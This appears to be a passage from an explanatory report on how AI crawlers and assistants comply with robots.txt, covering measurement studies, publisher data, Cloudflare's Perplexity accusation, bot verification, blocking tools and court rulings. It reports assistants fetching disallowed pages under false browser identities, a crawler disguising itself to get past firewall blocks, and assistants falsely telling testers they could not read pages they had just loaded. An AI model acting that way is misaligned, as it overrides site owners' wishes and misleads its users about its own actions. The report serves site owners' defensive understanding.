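| Headless browsers | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |
| All categories | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |

SEO crawlers gather data for companies that help websites rank higher in search results. Headless browsers are ordinary browsers that software runs without a visible window, and scrapers often use them.

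Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. Average compliance does fall, but many bots scored well on the 30-second wait because they already visited slowly. When the researchers compared each bot with its own behaviour under the original file, they found that more bots changed in response to the stricter rules. Of the 27 bots for which they publish this comparison, six improved by a statistically significant amount when the file asked them to wait, twelve when it limited them to one directory, and twelve when it closed the site.

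Some category averages are also misleading. The figures for AI assistants are identical to ChatGPT-User's own scores, so they appear to describe a single bot. When robots.txt disallowed the whole site, ChatGPT-User requested only that file. When the file left one directory open, the bot scored only 0.131, no better than under the original rules. The study does not explain the difference.

The low average for search engine crawlers is doubtful for another reason. The five that Kim and colleagues list individually all scored at least 0.363 when the site was closed, so the 0.186 average must include other bots with lower scores. These may be the exempt bots, which had permission to fetch pages.

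The score for the closed site is also flawed, because it rises each time a bot rereads robots.txt. A bot that fetched ten forbidden pages would score 0.9 if it read the file 90 times, but 0.5 if it read the file ten times. Kim and colleagues also left out bots that made fewer than five requests under any version of the file, so their results would omit a bot that read the closed site's file twice and obeyed it by leaving.

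Nine of 34 bots never requested robots.txt during the test of the 30-second wait, nor did 15 of 47 in each of the stricter tests. These bots included the programs that make link previews for Slack and Skype. Googlebot-Image didn't request it either, but Googlebot did, and an operator can let one bot read the rules for several. A missing request is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a bot is ignoring the rules.

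Kim and colleagues also measured how often bots checked robots.txt on three other university sites, where the rules did not change. Archiving bots and general scrapers that read the file at all reread it at least every 12 hours. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers read it in every seven-day period. As the researchers describe the measure, a bot would also fail it by not visiting for a week, which is more likely for fetchers that come only when a person asks a question.

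Scrapers can make a well-known bot look disobedient by using its name as their user agent. To estimate how often this happened, Kim and colleagues looked up the network behind each request. If more than 90% of a bot's requests came from one network, they treated requests from other networks as probably false. They found such requests for 18 bots, but the numbers were small, such as 33 of 9,103 for Googlebot and 381 of 15,132 for Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu, so false user agents explain little of the measured disobedience.

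The method can mistake real crawlers for impostors, and it can miss impostors. It flagged a network with Ahrefs in its name when checking AhrefsBot, which is run by the SEO company Ahrefs. The university's security tools had also blocked some impostors before their requests reached the data, so sites without such tools probably see more of them.

### Publishers' logs

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) is one of a series of reports on AI bots visiting the sites of TollBit's publisher customers. TollBit sells bot monitoring, licensed access to publishers' pages and a paywall for bots, so it has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt is not enough. The series covers far more sites than any academic study, but its bypass counts include bots whose operators claim an exemption.

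| Period | What TollBit measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2024 | requests by AI bots that bypassed robots.txt | 3.3% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | the same | 13.26% |
| Late 2025 | how often AI bots ignored robots.txt | about 30%; ChatGPT-User 42% |
| First half of 2026 | identified AI page fetchers that reached disallowed addresses on European sites | about 15% |

The first two figures come from TollBit (2025), which says that crawlers from ByteDance, OpenAI, Meta, Perplexity and Amazon sometimes bypass the rules. Bots bypassed robots.txt more than 26 million times in March 2025, according to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025). TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reported the figures for late 2025. Many of ChatGPT-User's bypasses in that period probably came before OpenAI changed its policy on the bot that December.

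The rate can rise without individual bots becoming less obedient. Because it is measured over all requests, it also goes up when more sites publish rules or when disobedient bots account for more of the traffic. TollBit found that publishers added relatively few new rules in the second quarter of 2025, while visits by user-triggered fetchers grew faster than those by other AI bots. A change in the mix of bots could explain part of the increase during 2025.

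TollBit's customers also write many more rules than most site owners do. By June 2025, 73% of the sites in one group TollBit tracked disallowed GPTBot, more than four times the share that AnswerIndex found among popular sites in November 2026. A bot that behaves the same way on every site will therefore have a much higher bypass rate in TollBit's data than in an ordinary sample of websites.

PPC Land, citing Search Engine Journal, reports TollBit's European results for the first half of 2026. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot (from the AI search company You.com) each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them in robots.txt. ChatGPT-User did so on more sites than any other page fetcher, and more sites disallow it. The fall from about 30% to 15% doesn't show that compliance improved, because the newer figure covers only one region and one kind of bot, and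 it counts fetchers, while the 2025 reports counted requests.

Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reports that these results come from a sample of 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. At the median European site, bots ignored the rules nearly three times as often as at the median North American one. Nobody has established why, but TollBit's co-founder Olivia Joslin suggested that AI companies want text in Europe's many languages. Cloudflare and DataDome, a company that blocks bots, told Digiday that their own data did not show the same regional gap in AI scraping. A researcher at the news media association INMA pointed out that TollBit's 456 European customers may be unusual.

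*Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a survey of people who run online museum, library and archive collections, concludes that robots.txt is not currently an effective way to stop bots from overwhelming these collections. Few respondents had been tracking bots before a surge caused a crisis, so most could not measure how often bots bypassed robots.txt, but their experience shows that good behaviour by the best-known crawlers isn't enough to keep a site online.

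### Assistants sent to a disallowed page

A tester can send a user-triggered fetcher to a chosen address, and so can test assistants one at a time. Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?* describes such a test of twelve assistants on a small working website. Each assistant had its own two pages, at unguessable addresses that no other page linked to. The site's robots.txt file allowed one page and disallowed the other. Each page contained a secret reference number.

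The testers pasted each address into the assistant's chat and asked for a summary and the number. A correct number showed that the assistant had read the page, and the server log recorded how the request had arrived.

ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the page that robots.txt disallowed. Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, Mistral, Grok, DeepSeek, Qwen, ERNIE and Kimi all did. Mistral's bot used its real name in the request. Six others used browser names or other false user agents, so a site owner who searched the log for known AI bots would have missed them.

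Some of the nine acted within their companies' stated policies. Gemini's visit, for example, fits Google's policy on user-triggered fetchers. Meta's request is harder to excuse because it carried the name Meta-WebIndexer, a crawler that Meta says will follow robots.txt. Perplexity complied more fully than its own policy requires.

The test covered one site and gave each assistant a single chance to break the rule, so a different prompt or another day might have produced a different result. The test does clearly show that the assistants' accounts of their own access are unreliable. Perplexity told the testers that it could not access a page its bot had just loaded, and other assistants made similar false statements.

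*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, conducted between September and November 2026. The researchers, based at the Saudi university KAUST, ran two websites and asked AI models questions about the sites' pages. They reached OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI mainly through their APIs, the interfaces that other software uses. Each page address included a tag for the service, so the researchers could trace a request to its source even if the user agent was false.

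Anthropic's Claude-User had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. ChatGPT-User was never seen requesting the file. xAI's fetcher identified itself as a Mac browser and typically sent six requests for each question. Chen and colleagues found no robots.txt requests they could attribute to xAI, but such requests could not carry the tag they used for attribution. They also tested ten consumer apps, of which one clearly requested robots.txt before its first page, five did not, two gave unclear results and two fetched no page.

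Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but their evidence is indirect because both test sites allowed every crawler on every page, so no fetcher could have broken a rule. ChatGPT-User might use rules that another OpenAI bot has collected. In an earlier experiment, TollBit saw OAI-SearchBot request a test site's robots.txt several times. Sharing rules in this way would reconcile the new finding with ChatGPT's good result in the twelve-assistant test. Alternatively, ChatGPT's behaviour may have changed between the two tests, or the consumer app and the API may work differently.

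Chen and colleagues also tested whether the services obey the Retry-After header. A busy server can send this header with a 429 or 503 status code to specify how long a visitor should wait before trying again. The researchers set the wait at ten seconds, and none of the three services waited and then retried. After a 503, OpenAI retried too early. Anthropic gave up after one request, which spared the server further load. xAI sent its usual batch of overlapping requests.

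### Why the results differ

The unit of counting makes the largest difference. Suppose that a site closes one directory to all bots and logs 10,000 page requests from five named bots in a week. All the numbers and names here are invented:

| Bot | Requests for open pages | Requests for disallowed pages |
|---|---|---|
| AlderBot | 9,000 | 0 |
| BirchBot | 600 | 0 |
| CedarBot | 190 | 10 |
| DogwoodBot | 95 | 5 |
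| ElmBot | 55 | 45 |
| Total | 9,940 | 60 |

Of the 10,000 requests in the log, 60 broke the rule, a bypass rate of 0.6%. Three of the five bots broke it at least once, a rate of 60%. The rate by request is much lower because AlderBot, which obeys the rule, sent most of the requests, while the rate by bot counts a bot with one bypass the same as a bot with 45.

An analyst might also exempt ElmBot, because people trigger its visits. Without it, 15 of 9,900 requests (0.15%) and two of the four remaining bots (50%) broke the rule. If a sixth program had copied the whole closed directory while identifying itself as an ordinary browser, a count of named bots would miss it and none of these rates would change.

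The published studies also measure different things. Liu and colleagues counted bots that obeyed, TollBit's 13.26% is a share of requests, and the figure of nearly half for ChatGPT-User is a share of European sites that name it. A bot that made one forbidden request on each of those sites would get the same site-based figure as one that copied them all.

Compliance figures also depend on whether a bot had the chance to break a rule. Twelve of the bots that Liu and colleagues listed never visited, so it is unknown whether they would have obeyed. In TollBit's 2026 data, 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land points out that a bot can't violate a rule if no rule names it. A low bypass count for a new fetcher may mean only that few site owners have heard of it.

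A crawler that follows robots.txt can appear to break its rules because it is using a stored copy of the file. RFC 9309 allows this, so a log may show a day of bypasses after a site owner adds a rule. The problem is greater for crawlers that work in bursts, as training crawlers do in TollBit's data. A burst on the day after an owner tightens the rules can dominate the results of a two-week test.

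AI services also store the pages themselves, so one request in a server log can supply many answers. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI reused a stored page for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could reuse one for a day or more. All three used stored pages to answer other customers. An assistant might also keep quoting a page after its owner has disallowed it, without sending a request that the owner could count.

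### The record for each kind of bot

The two academic tests with disallow rules overlap for several training and search crawlers. The table sets the results from Liu and colleagues beside the scores from Kim and colleagues:

| Bot | Kind | Small test sites | Duke, one directory only | Duke, whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | training | obeyed | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot | training | obeyed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
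| Bytespider | training | disobeyed | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Amazonbot | search | obeyed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Applebot | search | obeyed | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| PerplexityBot | search | never visited | 0.900 | 0.202 |

An owner who disallows GPTBot or ClaudeBot across a whole site can reasonably expect both to stay away. Partial restrictions are less certain to work, because GPTBot scored low on the one-directory rule, although it complied significantly more than under the original file. CCBot and Meta-ExternalAgent also obeyed on the small test sites. Bytespider complied poorly in both academic tests and in TollBit's figures, so a disallow rule against it has little value.

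Search crawlers have a mixed record. Amazonbot obeyed in both tests, and OAI-SearchBot obeyed on the small sites. Applebot may have done poorly at Duke because of how it interprets robots.txt. Apple says in its documentation that Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot, and Duke's file gave Googlebot access to nearly everything. Under RFC 9309, Applebot should have followed the rules for all bots instead. Site owners can avoid the problem by naming Applebot in the file. PerplexityBot's score is harder to explain, since Perplexity promises that this bot follows robots.txt.

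Among user-triggered fetchers, Claude-User has the strongest evidence of compliance. It almost always read robots.txt before loading a page in the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues. In Search Engine World's test, the only one that gave it a rule to obey, it did not load the disallowed page. ChatGPT-User obeyed in November 2024 and when Duke disallowed its whole site in 2025, but TollBit later recorded frequent bypasses, so site owners can't rely on robots.txt to keep it out. Most other assistants tested ignored the file, as did nearly all the outside services behind GPT apps.

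Nobody has a reliable compliance rate for scrapers that conceal who runs them. They may account for a large share of AI traffic, but server logs list them as Chrome or Safari, like human readers. Known bots made only 42% of the page visits that Kim and colleagues analysed, and the rest came from an unknown mix of people and unidentified programs.

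## Identifying bots and blocking those that ignore the rules

Compliance figures cover only bots that identify themselves by name, because an analyst needs the name to tell a bot's requests from a reader's. The robots.txt rules for all bots apply to a scraper that calls itself Chrome, but an analyst can't tell from the log how many of the Chrome visits came from people, to whom robots.txt doesn't apply.

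The gap can also make companies that run named bots look more compliant than they are. If a company moved its forbidden requests to an unnamed scraper, its named bot would appear to follow the rules more often. To keep unnamed scrapers out, a site owner has to identify them by something other than a declared name and block their requests.

### How scrapers escape notice

Some scrapers falsely identify themselves as Googlebot to get the access that sites give to Google. They are easier to catch than scrapers posing as browsers, because Google publishes ways to check whether a visitor is really Googlebot, while no one provides a similar check for individual copies of Chrome.

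Internet addresses are a better clue, but still unreliable. A crawler in a data centre usually sends its requests from a few ranges of addresses, which a site owner can recognise and block. But some companies sell access to home internet connections, often through software bundled with a free app, and the household may not know. Requests that pass through thousands of homes look like visits from thousands of people. Blocking one of those addresses stops very few requests and may shut out the family that lives there.

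AI companies can also obtain a page's content without visiting the site. Some firms scrape search engine results and sell the text, including extracts from the listed sites. The site's own log shows only the search engine's crawler. A site owner who disallows GPTBot but not CCBot also leaves a copy in Common Crawl's public archive, where any developer can train on it. Liu and colleagues point out that when somebody reposts an artist's work on social media, the restrictions on the artist's own site don't apply to the repost.

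### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of disguising its crawlers to get around blocks. Corral, Singhal and colleagues explained in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* that the investigation began with complaints from Cloudflare's customers. These customers had disallowed Perplexity's bots in robots.txt and blocked PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User at the firewall, but Perplexity could still access their content.

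Cloudflare's researchers bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could have found through a link. They disallowed all bots in each site's robots.txt and added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared crawlers. They then asked Perplexity about the domains, and it described their contents in detail.

When the firewall stopped the declared crawler, requests arrived from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. It used addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between addresses and networks. Cloudflare built a fingerprint from the program's technical traits and matched it to traffic on tens of thousands of other domains. It estimated 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared user agent. If all of them were Perplexity's, a count based on the declared name would have missed 11% to 23% of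 the combined traffic.

Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped crawling. When Cloudflare removed the rule and served it a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other crawler followed. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawler.

Perplexity called the analysis technically flawed, and TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reported an apparent mix-up with a third-party service that Perplexity used. Slashdot's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare's Accusations of 'Stealth' AI Scraping Are Based On Embarrassing* quotes Perplexity as saying that Cloudflare's systems were "fundamentally inadequate" for telling assistants from threats. Perplexity argued that it fetched pages because users asked for them, and that Cloudflare was treating this as malicious scraping.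 Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal thought Perplexity made a strong case.

The new domains are Cloudflare's best evidence. Hardly anyone else could have known they existed, so the requests that followed a question to Perplexity almost certainly came from Perplexity or from a service working for it. A contractor would explain the unfamiliar addresses, but either way the site owner's block had failed and the site's text had ended up in Perplexity's answer.

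The traffic estimate is weaker because it depends on a fingerprint that Cloudflare did not publish in detail. If the third-party service had other customers, their requests might have matched the fingerprint too, and Perplexity's share of the traffic could be much smaller.

Ignoring robots.txt is the less serious part of the accusation. Perplexity had already said that Perplexity-User generally ignores the file when a person asks a question. That policy doesn't explain why, after a firewall blocked the declared bot, another request identified itself as a browser. The test provides no evidence about training, since the researchers only asked questions and read the answers.

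Cloudflare sells bot blocking and had opened a marketplace for paid crawling a month earlier, so it stood to gain from the accusation. But others had complained before. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* reports that the developer Robb Knight had found Perplexity ignoring robots.txt, and that Wired had found it doing the same on its own site and those of other Condé Nast titles. Perplexity stayed off the disallowed page in the 2026 test of twelve assistants, so its behaviour may have changed since.

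### How a site can verify a bot

The simplest check uses a list of internet addresses that the bot's operator publishes. If a request is labelled GPTBot but comes from an address that isn't on OpenAI's list, the server can refuse it. Liu and colleagues found such lists for nine of the 21 real AI bots they studied, including those of OpenAI, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. ClaudeBot, Bytespider and PerplexityBot had none at the time, though Perplexity had an official range by August 2025. Site owners have to keep their copies of these lists current, or they will block genuine bots that have moved to new addresses.

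Reverse DNS lookup can verify a crawler without a list of its addresses. DNS is the system that translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a reverse lookup finds the name for an address. When a visitor claims to be Googlebot, the server looks up the visitor's address and checks that the name belongs to one of Google's domains, such as googlebot.com. It then looks up that name to check that it points back to the same address. The second lookup is necessary because whoever controls an address can give it any name, but only Google controls where names under googlebot.com point. Google, Microsoft and Apple all support this method for their search crawlers, and it has long been the usual way to detect fake Googlebots.

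Web Bot Auth replaces the address check with a cryptographic signature. The operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The bot uses the private key to sign parts of each request, and the website uses the public key to verify the signature. An impostor can copy the bot's name but can't produce a valid signature. The method also works when a bot changes addresses or shares them with unrelated programs, as often happens on cloud servers.

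Signed requests are still at an early stage. SoftwareSeni's *How to govern AI crawler access to your website in 2026* describes Web Bot Auth as an IETF draft standard, and adoption figures are scarce. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses for its user, was already signing its requests by August 2025, according to Corral and colleagues.

A valid signature may not identify who is responsible for a bot's visit. Lee and Becker note in *Your site, your rules* that one platform can run bots for thousands of customers, and a site owner who trusts the platform may not trust all of its customers. They propose adding a line to each request that names the customer behind it.

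These checks let a site owner admit known bots with confidence and reserve tougher measures for all other visitors, including human readers. None of them can detect a scraper that identifies itself as an ordinary browser.

### Blocking on the site's own server

A website owner can configure the server to refuse requests by user agent or by address. To find out how common this is, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024, first as ordinary Chrome and then under two names associated with Anthropic, ClaudeBot and anthropic-ai. At 1,433 sites, or 14%, the server refused requests made under the Anthropic names. Only 35 of those sites also restricted the two names in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt miss most owners who block this way.

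Server rules of this kind only stop bots that give their real names. They also can't fully replace robots.txt. Google-Extended sends no requests for a server to refuse, and refusing Googlebot would also remove the site from Google Search.

A rate limit caps how many requests a client may make in a given time, and the server answers any beyond that with the status code 429. This suits an owner who objects to the load more than to the copying. A limit of 60 requests a minute for each IP address hardly affects readers and will slow a crawler that sends 1,000 a minute from one machine. It won't slow a crawler that spreads those 1,000 requests across 1,000 home IP addresses. It may also restrict students at a university where everyone reaches the web through one address.

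Proof-of-work pages make each visitor do some computing before the site opens. Anubis, a free program that many open-source software projects use, shows a waiting page while the visitor's browser solves a puzzle. The browser has to find a number that, when combined with text from the server, gives a hash (a fixed-length string calculated from data) beginning with a set number of zeros. The only practical way to find such a number is to keep trying different ones, but the server can check the answer with a single calculation.

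Each extra zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder, because the hash is written in hexadecimal digits, which have 16 possible values. A puzzle with four zeros takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. A modern laptop can do this in about a second or less, and the browser then keeps a cookie so the reader doesn't have to solve another puzzle for a while. A scraper that appears as a new visitor for every page has to solve one each time. At one second a page, a million pages would take almost 12 days of processor time. That might deter someone with a single rented server, but a company with a data centre would barely notice it. Simple scrapers that can't run a web page's code fail at any difficulty.

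Site owners can use decoy pages to catch bots. They add links that readers can't see, which lead to pages of generated filler with links to more decoys. A visitor that goes several pages deep is almost certainly a bot, and the server can then block it or keep serving it filler. Cloudflare offers a version called AI Labyrinth. Owners should disallow the decoy pages in robots.txt so that crawlers that obey the file stay out. Serving decoys also uses some of the server's capacity, which is a drawback for a site that is already overloaded.

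### Blocking through Cloudflare

A network service such as Cloudflare receives requests before they reach the website and can refuse them, so the site's server doesn't have to handle them. Because it handles traffic for many sites, it can also detect a scraper that sends only a few requests to each one. The undeclared crawler in the Perplexity case failed the tests Cloudflare uses to tell browsers from bots, so customers who had those tests switched on were already protected.

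Liu and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference, tested Cloudflare's Block AI Bots setting. At the time, no other such service offered AI-specific blocking. They put their own website behind Cloudflare and sent it requests under their 24 AI user agents and 590 other crawler names, with the setting off and then on. The setting blocked 17 of the 24 AI user agents but let the others through, including Applebot and OAI-SearchBot. Cloudflare did not publish the list of crawlers it blocked, so a site owner who turned the setting on could easily have believed that it covered every AI crawler. The researchers could determine the setting for 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites, and 107 of them (5.7%) had it on.

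The researchers sent all these requests themselves, using crawlers' names. Their test therefore shows which names the setting blocked in late 2024, but not how well it would have recognised a scraper that hid its identity.

In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced the single setting with separate controls for three kinds of behaviour. Lee and Becker define Search and Training as the work of search and training crawlers, and Agent as the work of user-triggered fetchers and AI agents that operate a browser for a person. A bot that does more than one of these gets more than one label. Site owners could allow each behaviour, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with advertising.

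Cloudflare also announced two changes for 15 September. For new domains, it would block Training and Agent bots by default on pages with ads. And if a customer blocked Training bots, Cloudflare would also block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, which it classes as both search and training crawlers. Site owners would then have had to choose between refusing AI training and appearing in Google Search.

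At the start of August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) relayed an anecdotal report that Cloudflare's AI blocking was already stopping Googlebot. Ipregistry's *Cloudflare's AI Blocks Are Breaking Googlebot* said that turning the setting off had restored access, and argued that Cloudflare's documentation had predicted the problem. But the documented change was not due until September, and Cloudflare later said that its training blocks had not previously applied to mixed-use crawlers, so it is unclear what stopped Googlebot in this case.

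Cloudflare then retreated from much of the plan. Lee (2026) announced in *Say it once* on 21 August that new sites would start with no blocks. If the owner says the site earns money from ads, the default disallows training but allows search. Lee also introduced a tool that writes robots.txt from the owner's Cloudflare settings, because some crawlers treat a mismatch between the file and the firewall as a reason to disregard the owner's wishes.

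The final version came on 15 September in Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), which presented a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft. It gave the label "Accountable" to mixed-use crawlers that could keep their access to sites refusing training. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, sets out the four choices that owners now have for Training:

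| Setting | Crawlers used only for training | Googlebot, Applebot, Bingbot |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | allowed | allowed |
| Disallow AI Training | blocked | allowed, with a no-training rule in robots.txt |
| Block on pages with ads | blocked on those pages | blocked on those pages |
| Block | blocked | blocked, so the site loses search crawling too |

The second setting lets a site refuse training without leaving search, but the site has to rely partly on crawler operators to comply. Cloudflare can block GPTBot at the network, but once Googlebot has fetched a page, only Google can keep that page out of training. Microsoft won't apply the no-training rule to pages fetched by Bingbot until early 2027.

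In August, Lee had set conditions for mixed-use crawlers that wanted to keep their access. Operators had to respect a no-training preference, offer an opt-out from AI summaries, show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm search results, and tell owners which of their pages were available for training. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026), no major operator met the last condition. Owners can't get this information from their own server logs.

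Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a later addition for user-triggered visits that lets site owners set separate rules for each of the most popular personal agents, so they can admit one company's assistant and refuse another's.

### What blocking costs

Stricter blocking turns away people as well as scrapers. Proof-of-work pages fail in browsers with JavaScript turned off and are slow on old phones. Readers who use a privacy service may share an IP address with a scraper and be blocked along with it.

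Researchers get blocked too. When Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites with an automated browser, 1,487 blocked it even when it used an ordinary Chrome user agent, and the team had to exclude them from its count. Archiving bots may also be blocked, because they too copy pages in bulk. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could trace the spread of AI rules on news sites only because the Internet Archive had kept old copies of the robots.txt files, and a site that blocks archiving bots along with AI crawlers leaves no such record.

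Blocking through a network service also gives a few companies great influence. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare wades into the battle over AI consent and compensation* points out that Cloudflare serves roughly a fifth of the internet, so its default settings act as standards. This gives Cloudflare bargaining power that no single website has, which may explain why Apple, Google and Microsoft came to an arrangement. But website owners depend on Cloudflare's judgment about which bots deserve access, and within eleven weeks in 2026 it announced three different treatments of Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training. Lee and Becker concede that their system of trusted bots may not suit people who can't safely be identifiable, and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

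Publishers may lose visitors even when they block AI crawlers only through robots.txt. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied news sites that disallowed AI crawlers before May 2024. They compared the change in visits after a site added its rules with the change over the same period at sites that had not yet added them or never did. For example, if visits fell by 10% in the first group and 3% in the second, the estimated effect of the rules would be a drop of roughly 7%. The comparison removes trends that affect all publishers, such as a quiet month for news.

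Zhao, of Rutgers Business School, and Berman, of the Wharton School, found that weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks. Their core sample had only 30 newspaper websites, though these were large. The traffic estimates came from the analytics companies SimilarWeb and Semrush and might include bots, so the researchers also examined the browsing histories of a panel of American households. Visits by these households fell by a similar amount, but the estimate was less precise, so the loss of human readers is less certain than the fall in total traffic. PPC Land also cites a 23.1% drop in monthly visits from the same research, but the April 2026 version of the paper gives 7% as its main result.

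Zhao and Berman think the most likely explanation is that AI assistants mentioned publishers less often after they blocked crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting their sites. Clicks on links in AI answers were still too rare to account for much of the lost traffic. But six weeks is a short time for such an effect to appear. A rule against a training crawler changes what future models learn, and a new model takes months to reach users. Rules against fetchers could have an effect sooner. Publishers also chose when to block, and those that did may have had other reasons to lose traffic in the same weeks.

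The study period ended as Google introduced AI Overviews, so the effect may be larger or smaller now that far more people get their news from generated answers. Some publishers in the study dropped their rules in 2024. Some of them may have done so more because of payment than because of lost readers, since Liu and colleagues found that several large publishers had removed restrictions after signing data deals with AI companies.

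## Whether ignoring robots.txt breaks the law

A site owner whose rules and blocks have failed can still go to court. No American statute requires bots to obey robots.txt, so owners there have to rely on laws written for other purposes, such as contract law or the law against hacking. European copyright law comes closer to requiring this, because it lets rightsholders refuse some kinds of copying through machine-readable notices. Courts have rarely dealt with robots.txt. Goldman reports in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that a search for "robots.txt" or "robot exclusion" in a large database of American cases returned only 17 results.

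Most recent American rulings are on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. A claimant who gets past this stage still has to prove the facts.

### The law against breaking digital locks

Section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, it requires people to apply information or go through a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is a simple example.

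Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, Mashable and IGN, brought a claim against OpenAI under this law, alleging that GPTBot had scraped its websites although their robots.txt files disallowed it. On 15 December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn.

Ziff Davis also proposed a new version of its complaint, which stressed that reputable operators program their bots to obey the file automatically. It also alleged that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt to keep GPTBot out, had found that compliance hindered its work, and had reconfigured the bot to bypass the file. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, rejected this version on 18 December. Even on this account, the file has no effect unless a bot's maker chooses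 to have the bot read and follow it, so it remains a request. Stein did not decide whether GPTBot had ignored any rules. In the academic tests, GPTBot obeyed rules that closed a whole site.

A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, but this reasoning will be hard to argue against because RFC 9309 describes its rules in much the same way.

The ruling also leaves open whether copying the pages infringes copyright. In the United States that usually depends on whether the copying is fair use, which courts judge by factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the work. A robots.txt rule can at most be evidence in such a case. Two older rulings differ on what the absence of a rule means. In Field v. Google (2006), a court held that an author who knew how to keep his pages out of Google's cache, and chose not to, had given Google an implied licence to store them. In Associated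 Press v. Meltwater (2013), another court refused to treat a missing robots.txt rule as permission to copy news articles.

### Suits over scraped search results

A site that tests its visitors has a better DMCA claim than one that only publishes a robots.txt file. Google introduced such a test, SearchGuard, in January 2025. It sends a small program to any browser it does not recognise, and the browser has to return information about itself before the search results load. Most scrapers fail the test, which human visitors rarely notice.

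SerpApi, a Texas company with about 42 employees, sells the contents of Google's results pages. According to Google, SerpApi disguises its queries as human ones, solves SearchGuard's challenge once, and shares the resulting pass with machines around the world. Google sued in December 2025. The DMCA sets damages at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports SerpApi's calculation that even the minimum would total $7.06 trillion on Google's count of queries, which implies about 35 billion queries.

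Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, has dismissed the case twice. Her first order, on 20 July 2026, permanently ended the claim over ordinary search results. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains that Google had described its results as collections of public information that only sometimes include copyrighted material. If a results page contains no copyrighted material, SearchGuard has no copyrighted work to protect there.

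Google could still try to save a narrower claim about images and other licensed material in the information boxes beside its results, but it had to show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. It cited its licence from Reddit, two unnamed partners and its own privacy policy as sources of that authority. On 9 November the judge found all four inadequate and gave Google until 30 November to amend the complaint again. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that missing the deadline would end the case for good, and that the judge has not ruled SerpApi's scraping lawful.

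Reddit has done better with a similar claim in New York. In October 2025 it sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity for taking Reddit posts from Google's results. Reddit (2025) alleged that the three scraping companies had opened almost three billion results pages containing its material in two weeks of July 2025. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported on 31 July that Judge Paul Engelmayer had let most of the DMCA claims against SerpApi and Perplexity go ahead.

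| Issue | Google v. SerpApi, California | Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity, New York |
|---|---|---|
| Does SearchGuard protect copyrighted work? | not on ordinary results pages; possibly where they show licensed material | plausibly, because some excerpts from Reddit posts are creative enough |
| Did the copyright owners authorise it? | Google has not shown this | plausibly, through Reddit's user agreement and its deal with Google |
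| Would disguising automated queries count as circumvention? | yes | yes |
| Position | dismissed on 9 November 2026, with leave to amend until 30 November | most DMCA claims continue |

SerpApi argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can open. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that lets residents into a house and keeps others out, according to a law firm's summary, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). He also held that Perplexity could be liable for circumvention even though it used SerpApi's tool, because it allegedly set the terms of the queries and ran them itself. Hiring a contractor to do its scraping may therefore not protect an AI company from a claim.

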